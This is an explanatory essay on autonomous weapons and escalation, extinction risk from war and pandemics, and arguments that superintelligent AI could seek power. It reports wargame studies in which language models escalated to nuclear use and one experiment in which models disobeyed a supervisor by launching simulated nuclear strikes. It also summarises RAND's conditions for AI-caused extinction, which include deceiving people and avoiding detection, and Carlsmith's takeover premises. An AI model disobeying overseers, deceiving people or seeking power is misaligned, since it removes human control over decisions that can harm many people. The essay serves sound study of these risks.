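Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had asked for negotiations on rules to stop or limit machines killing without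 human control. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of another two-year delay.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still make them less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them in huge numbers.

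Checking compliance would also be difficult. The US arms company Anduril makes Altius drones that, Just Security reports, can carry out an entire mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. If a software update could remove that step, an inspector could not be sure how an army would later use the drone. Counting missiles in silos is much easier. Rules on sales, testing and records of human decisions might work better than a ban that depends on inspecting the hardware.

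Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous systems.

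A November 30 Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent (2026) gives the new Autonomous Warfare Command until October 1, 2027 to begin operating. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop US drones than the United States spends to send them. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

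The command's name doesn't mean all its drones will choose their own targets. Just Security interprets the 2023 directive as showing that the Pentagon has not so far authorised the use of any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. If the command keeps to its schedule, it will be operating before the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft.

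## How autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a clash between two patrols can grow into a war between nuclear-armed states. Escalation can start with something nobody ordered, such as a misfire, or with a deliberate order that looks more threatening to the other side than the person who gave it realised. Autonomous weapons could cause escalation in either way, but every proposed mechanism faces a reasonable objection.

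### Speed and untested encounters

When a person must approve each attack, the delay gives someone time to notice a false alarm. A weapon that fires back within a second removes that time. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a US think tank, some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to keep up, and some Americans speak of "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. For example, a ceasefire order might never reach drones whose radio links the enemy had jammed.

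Most of a war is much slower than fighting between autonomous weapons. Ships take days to reach a battle, and a government can spend a week deciding how to respond to the loss of a patrol boat. Speed matters most when a few minutes of fighting could destroy something vital to a government, such as its missile launchers.

Armies also can't test their weapons against an enemy's secret software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two automated forces each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. After ten exchanges, the fighting is about six times as intense, which takes only five minutes if each exchange lasts 30 seconds. One side can stop this escalation by showing enough restraint. If it answers with 30% less force than it received, the fighting dies down even if the other side still answers with 20% more. But commanders may fear that an enemy would exploit their restraint.

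The 2010 flash crash was the stock-market counterpart of such a "flash war". Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no institution can pause two opposing armies in the same way.

### Cheaper fighting, unknown attackers and lost signals

A government that sends machines instead of soldiers risks fewer of its own people, so it may start fights it would otherwise avoid. The United States carried out drone strikes for years in Pakistan and Yemen, where it was very unlikely to send large numbers of troops. Those campaigns support the claim that drones make force easier to use, but neither grew into a war between major powers. Using machines reduces the risk to a government's people less when the enemy is strong, because the enemy can strike back at cities and bases.

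Attacks by autonomous weapons may be harder to attribute, since there is no pilot to capture and perhaps no radio signal to trace. When drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. A government might retaliate against the wrong country after such an attack, or a third party might stage one to start a war between two others. But doubt can also slow retaliation. The United States responded to the Saudi attack with sanctions and extra troops rather than air strikes.

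Machines may miss signals of restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The Center for AI Safety recounts that the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing. A machine with orders to fire when attacked would have fired the torpedo. But the human captain misread the signal too, and an uncrewed submarine could have had orders not to respond at all, because it would have had no crew to protect.

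### The fear of being struck first

A government may attack because it expects to be attacked. Suppose it would lose *a* by striking first. If it waits, it loses *b* if its rival attacks and nothing otherwise. If it puts the probability of an attack at *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *qb*. Striking first looks better when *qb* > *a*, or *q* > *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, the threshold for striking first is a 40% chance of being attacked. If faster weapons make a surprise attack more damaging and raise *b* to 160, the threshold falls to 25%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30% would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though its rival has become no more hostile.

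The rival can do the same calculation. When each side knows the other has a lower threshold, both have reason to raise their estimates of *q*, which brings them closer to striking. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Autonomous weapons could also make the estimates less accurate, because much of their strength lies in software, which a rival can't see in satellite images. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how changing perceptions of military power could themselves lead to escalation.

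The model leaves out much of what keeps governments from attacking. In it, *q* is fixed, but in practice waiting gives diplomats time to reduce *q* and intelligence officers time to discover a mistake. The model also assumes that the rival can do little after a first strike. If retaliation added 100 to the loss from striking first, the threshold would be 140/160, or about 0.88. If striking first were at least as harmful as being struck, no value of *q* could justify it. Nuclear-armed states therefore spend heavily on weapons that would survive a first strike, and anything that makes those weapons look vulnerable is dangerous.

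### War games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early war game in which human players managed a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to escalation that nobody intended. If players show resolve by giving machines more freedom to act, they do so when it is most dangerous. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Because this was a single exploratory game, it can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

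In a wargame described in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second part, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but found no effect on what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a small effect. Still, if real officers allow reliable and unreliable weapons the same autonomy, human supervision will prevent fewer accidents than its designers expect.

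Language models then played the same game in place of the teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

### Language models as national leaders

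*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with no human players. In each one, copies of a single language model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

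"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five language models in simulated wargames and scored their actions by how much they escalated the conflict. A nuclear attack scored 60 points, other violent escalation 28 and a de-escalating action −2, so it took 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start. In the neutral scenario, which began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

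Newer models produced more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement.

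At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a scenario about the fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In the same scenario, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation because the more aggressive side gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Random accidents also made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen, and they caused two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents. Accidents affected 46 of roughly 650 actions, too few to account directly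 for most of the escalation, though each may have provoked a response.

Other researchers' games turned out differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They were surprised that the players at first avoided war, though the players did stage nuclear demonstrations. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games. War broke out in 65% of the standard games, 42.5% of the games in which players could communicate, and every game that the models knew would end after ten rounds. The last result agrees with Payne's finding about deadlines. War was probably more common in these games because a player has less reason to protect its reputation when no future rounds remain.

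In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. The models recommended one or the other more often when advising North Korea (31%) than when advising the United States (10%).

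### What the games show about AI advisers

These experiments are weak evidence about how armies would behave. They tested language models choosing national strategy, not the software that steers a drone towards a tank, and in a real government, ministers and officers can object to a reckless plan. The results also varied greatly with the set-up, from 95% in Payne's games to under 2% in Jensen's questions.

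These studies are better evidence about AI advisers than about autonomous weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. A leader who asks a model only once may mistake a fairly random answer for a firm judgement. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers but not in others.

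A model's advice on whether to launch a nuclear attack can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which a nuclear attack guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Because launching always won the game, the launch rates are little evidence of what models would advise in a real crisis, but a sound adviser should give the same advice in every language.

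An adviser can also do harm by leaving out an option. No model in Payne's games made even a minimal concession, although concessions were on the list of actions. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. A leader whose AI adviser never proposed a concession might think the only choices were different degrees of force.

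In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. Rivera and colleagues add that busy officials might approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. An agent with formal authority to act could be more dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of 12 models disobeyed a supervisor by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

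### Threats to nuclear forces

Conventional weapons can make nuclear war more likely by threatening the forces that a state would use to retaliate. Both sides then have more reason to strike first, because the attacker would face weaker retaliation and the vulnerable state could lose its forces if it waited. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat from misuse of advanced AI, partly because automation could undermine nuclear deterrence. Martin's ratings are based on intuition, but it is plausible that automation could have this effect.

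Submarines are usually the most secure of these forces because they are hard to find at sea. Large numbers of underwater drones could search for them while aerial drones searched for mobile missile launchers on land. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines and launchers at about the same time, since even one missed submarine could destroy many cities. Even before such a search was technically possible, a government that suspected its submarines were vulnerable might put its other missiles on higher alert or give more officers the power to launch them.

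Ukraine's drones have hit parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 they reportedly damaged a radar station built to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and in 2025 Operation Spiderweb struck bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. Russia might have reacted differently if American drones had done the same damage.

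A state can also automate its nuclear weapons themselves. RAND has described Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross the ocean and attack the US coast after an American first strike. A weapon that is hard to destroy in advance might calm Russian fears of a first strike. Status-6 would take days to arrive at about 100 kilometres an hour, so its speed is less of a concern than the risk that Russia would be unable to recall it if it was out of contact.

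Automation may also help governments make threats. Leaders may seem unwilling to start a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, but a machine that retaliates automatically takes the decision away from them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, governments have a strategic reason to give up some human control, even if they also fear accidents.

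According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not. The American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. These promises still allow AI to analyse warnings and recommend responses, and the person who decides may know only what the software has reported.

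### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported that it was false because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

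Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war. Even if they had launched because of the satellite data, humans would still have made the decision. Petrov's judgement was useful because he had some time to doubt the satellites and another sensor to compare them with. A missile from the United States took about half an hour to arrive, but one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps ten minutes.

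A better machine might also have rejected the alarm, for instance by requiring satellites and radar to agree. Designers could program in Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles, but an enemy that learned of a rule to ignore small attacks might begin with a small attack. Designers also could not train or test a warning system on real nuclear attacks between major powers, because there have never been any. Relying on people is not clearly safe either. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

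### How autonomy could prevent escalation

AI could strengthen deterrence by helping leaders assess threats faster and more accurately, according to Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), who wrote about conflict in space for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. When a satellite fails, for example, quick evidence that debris had hit it might prevent retaliation for an attack that never happened. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that relying on AI in such decisions will be destabilising because it replaces human empathy and intuition. The two views conflict less if AI checks for false alarms and people with time to think decide what to do.

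Machines also don't panic. A frightened sailor may shoot at an approaching boat because waiting could get them killed, but a government can order an uncrewed boat to hold fire even if the enemy destroys it. This only reduces the risk of escalation if the government gives that order, and a navy that expects to lose expensive equipment may prefer to let the boat shoot first.

Governments may find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than the deaths of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the downing of an unmanned drone. He would probably have found it much harder to call off the strike if the aircraft had carried a crew.

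For the same reason, an enemy may be more willing to attack machines. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, according to RAND's war game. If replacing crews with machines tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk of war would still rise by about half.

The risk of escalation depends heavily on where governments send autonomous weapons and what they allow the weapons to do. A drone programmed to hold fire over disputed waters may reduce the risk, while an armed drone following a rival's missile submarine probably increases it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Governments could similarly agree to keep their drones away from one another's nuclear forces, without first settling which drones count as autonomous.

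## Whether an attack or a war could end humanity

Lists of AI dangers rarely include an argument that mass death would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say this step needs its own evidence, because worldwide disruption doesn't imply that civilization will collapse, and a collapse doesn't imply extinction.

### Why it is hard to kill everyone

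Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Scattered survivors might struggle to find one another, so recovery would depend more on communities that escape entirely.

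Some communities would probably escape, because isolation protects people even when nobody understands the disease. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Famine also becomes less deadly as the population falls. The world's grain stores hold very roughly 30% of a year's consumption, which would feed everyone for less than four months. The same grain could in principle feed 100 million people for about 25 years. Much of it would rot or be out of reach, but hunger alone is still unlikely to kill the last survivors everywhere.

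People can also fight back, though this protection is less reliable. Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited* that scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. But he also thinks that health agencies performed worse than he had expected, and that countries and political factions united against the virus for only a few months. A much deadlier pandemic might kill or scatter the people needed to make a vaccine.

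### RAND's search for an extinction threat

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by a three-person team led by Vermeer. The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

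The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely but could not rule it out. Vermeer's own article is slightly more alarming and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The team judged that heating the planet could cause extinction but was unsure how AI would be instrumental.

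They also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

RAND considers extinction implausible in all three cases unless someone is deliberately trying to cause it. If that is right, there is strong reason to doubt that an accidental war fought with autonomous weapons could cause extinction. Most people who might misuse a jailbroken model are also unlikely to cause it, because very few of them want to kill everyone, including themselves. An AI with the goal of eliminating humanity would meet the first condition, intent, but that does not show whether anyone will build one.

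The report is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because a far more intelligent system might find a route to extinction that three researchers did not. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. But nobody can test a claim that some unknown route exists.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI which had already taken control could take its time and carry out any plan it chose. This is reasonable, since such an AI could acquire the missing capabilities over decades. But the objection assumes that humans have already lost control, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. It gives no reason to think that an attack or a war between humans would kill everyone.

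RAND's conclusions about nuclear weapons also depend on how governments control them now. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the team thought strict safeguards would "at present" prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in the decision to launch. Weaker safeguards would make nuclear war more likely without making such a war more likely to kill everyone.

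### How deadly a nuclear war could be

The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer argues that people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

The greatest danger to people far from the fighting is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through famine. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and predicted much milder cooling, because they expected less soot to reach the upper atmosphere.

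The disagreement is largely about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test at full scale. Later studies don't necessarily help settle it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths. But it uses existing simulations that start with either 5 million or 150 million tonnes of soot, so it isn't independent evidence that a war would produce that much.

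Even the worst of these estimates would leave about 3 billion people alive. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. He has since explained that he didn't put it higher partly because there is no known scientific mechanism by which all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization.

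That reassurance applies only to current arsenals. Ord expected them to grow, because the last treaty limiting US and Russian stockpiles was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. 80,000 Hours adds that a war between great powers would be more likely to end in extinction if AI had helped them develop new weapons of mass destruction.

### Why engineered pandemics worry people more

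Ord estimates the risk from pandemics over the same century at 1 in 10,000 for natural ones and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. He explains the difference in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have been about 37%. So the total natural risk was probably no higher than roughly 1 in 2,000 per century.

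This record provides no evidence about the risk from weapons. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing the host benefits a disease only when it helps the disease spread, but someone designing a weapon could aim to kill as many people as possible. The record is also a less reliable guide to natural pandemics than to asteroids, because aeroplanes now carry infections around the world in a day, though people also have medicine that their ancestors lacked.

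Others put the risk much lower. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued in 2017 for more spending on biosecurity, but they considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimate is too high. Ord presents his numbers as rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from engineered pathogens anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring forum post, questions whether anyone can be even that precise.

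An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gives a rough idea of how experts have judged the step from mass death to extinction. The participants' median estimates, for the period up to 2100, were:

| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Extinction | Extinction estimate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |
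| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 100 |

The participants were a small group who already took these dangers seriously, and dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate. But even this group thought that a disaster that killed a billion people would usually leave survivors.

Ord's 1 in 30 covers military programmes as well as terrorists and cults, so it is not an estimate of the danger from jailbroken models. He notes that small groups have far fewer resources than armies. The main laboratory and planning trials of AI assistance tested work on known viruses. Success at such work could lead to a terrible pandemic, but designing a disease that could reach and kill everyone would be much harder. The evidence of uplift therefore supports concern about a global catastrophe far more than concern about extinction.

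### Whether survivors would rebuild

Past societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, yet governments, churches and universities survived, and the population recovered over roughly two centuries. After the palace societies of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks lost writing for some 400 years, then regained it.

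The Greeks regained writing by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who lived across the sea. Every past collapse was regional, so people elsewhere kept the knowledge that the survivors had lost. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no one to relearn it from. In the Americas, epidemics and conquest killed about 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived, and colonists took most of the survivors' land. Humanity recovered its numbers, but many of those peoples never regained control of their own future.

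A modern collapse would also leave survivors with different resources than past collapses did. People have already mined much of the most accessible coal and ore, and far fewer now know how to grow food without machines. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks recovery would be likely, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he still argues for leaving coal in the ground, partly because survivors might need it to industrialise again. On the other hand, survivors would have domesticated crops, millions of books, and cities full of refined metal. They could start with much simpler technology than we have now, and wouldn't need to restore the world's computer-chip industry to have a good future.

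A collapse that lasted a thousand years would be horrific but not necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance of extinction over those thousand years would be about 1 in 200. RAND warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. This may not matter much for natural threats, because humans survived nearly all of their 2,000 centuries in small groups with stone tools. It would matter more if the next catastrophe were another engineered disease, or if it came before the survivors had learned to feed themselves.

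### Wars and attacks as risk factors

A disaster that people survive could still lead to an existential catastrophe later. A weakened government might be unable to stop the next attack, or leaders who feared defeat might give AI systems more authority than they would in peacetime. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that a catastrophe could speed up the loss of human control.

The development of nuclear weapons shows how war can change the risks that governments accept. American scientists began the work largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1942 they considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project went on, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons after the war. A government that gave an AI system authority during a war might likewise let the system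 keep it afterwards.

But disasters can also make people more careful. The Cuban missile crisis led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and helped bring about a partial ban on nuclear tests. Covid, by contrast, Ord says, led to surprisingly little new spending on defences against future pandemics. These cases don't show whether a catastrophe would generally raise or lower the dangers that follow it.

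The indirect danger can still exceed the direct one. 80,000 Hours estimates a 1 in 3 chance of a war between great powers before 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's future directly, and would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes from 6% to 7%. After accounting for the chance of war, the direct risk would be 1 in 3,000 and the indirect risk 1 in 300, or ten times as high.

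Wars would need to have a much larger effect to account for most existential risk. Let *c* be the chance of a war, *b* the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes if there is no war, and *w* that chance if there is a war. Ignoring the small direct risk from war, the total risk is *b* + *c*(*w* − *b*). War accounts for more than half of this only if *c*(*w* − *b*) > *b*, which means *w*/*b* > 1 + 1/*c*. If the chance of war is 1 in 3, war would have to make an existential catastrophe from other causes more than four times as likely, for example by raising its chance from 6% to over 24%.

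For that to happen, there would have to be another danger that could end humanity's future, such as a superintelligence that developers were close to building. The war would have to make governments much more reckless with it, and they would have to be unable to take back any control they gave up. The war would also have to spare the industry that AI depends on. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could delay superintelligence by years, and a full nuclear exchange could delay it much longer. A long, frightening rivalry that left the data centres running might therefore be more dangerous in this way than a war between the rivals.

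## The argument that superintelligence would take control

A pandemic or a nuclear war might make it hard for survivors to rebuild, but an AI system that had taken control could deliberately stop them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The argument therefore depends heavily on what AI systems would want. Here, an AI system "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings.

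### Superintelligence, human-level AI and narrow systems

Superintelligence would far outperform the best humans at almost every important intellectual task. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses a looser definition that doesn't require a wide margin. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence, would match people across most tasks. A narrow system excels in one field, as chess programs have done since one beat the world champion in 1997.

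Human-level AI could have large advantages even without better judgement than a person, because developers can copy it and run it faster. Carlsmith points out that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but thousands of copies of a good engineer, working without rest, could do work that no human team could match.

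The leading models of 2026 don't fit any of these categories well. They beat experts at some kinds of research and persuasion, but GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think human ability comes mainly from mastery of tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. This is a good reason not to compare a machine with an unaided person. But the argument assumes that people with AI will keep outperforming AI alone, and in chess they stopped doing so years ago.

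### Whether AI could speed up its own progress

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build something better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, predicting that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, to include AI that alters itself or builds new systems, whether the gains taper off or lead to an explosion.

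In this broad sense, it has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

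Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether progress would accelerate depends on which effect is stronger. Researchers measure this with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles once. If AI did all the research, progress would gradually slow if *r* was below 1, continue at a steady rate if *r* was exactly 1, and accelerate for as long as *r* stayed above 1.

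Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the returns from making AI more efficient at 1.07, but with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are compatible with either fading progress or an intelligence explosion.

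Several things could slow AI progress even if *r* is high. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Large training runs can take three months or more. If each generation needed one, there could be only about four generations a year, however good the AI researchers became. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a bigger gain in one generation need not shorten the time it takes to produce the next. Developers can partly avoid the delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

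Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Carlsmith's argument about takeover doesn't depend on an explosion. Faster progress would increase the danger by leaving people less time to correct mistakes, but he thinks humans could also lose control gradually, to many systems rather than one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

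Carlsmith's report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is about systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system need not be superintelligent, since it could be worse than humans at many other things.

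He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The short names in the table follow a later paper by David Thorstad.

| What would happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
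| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

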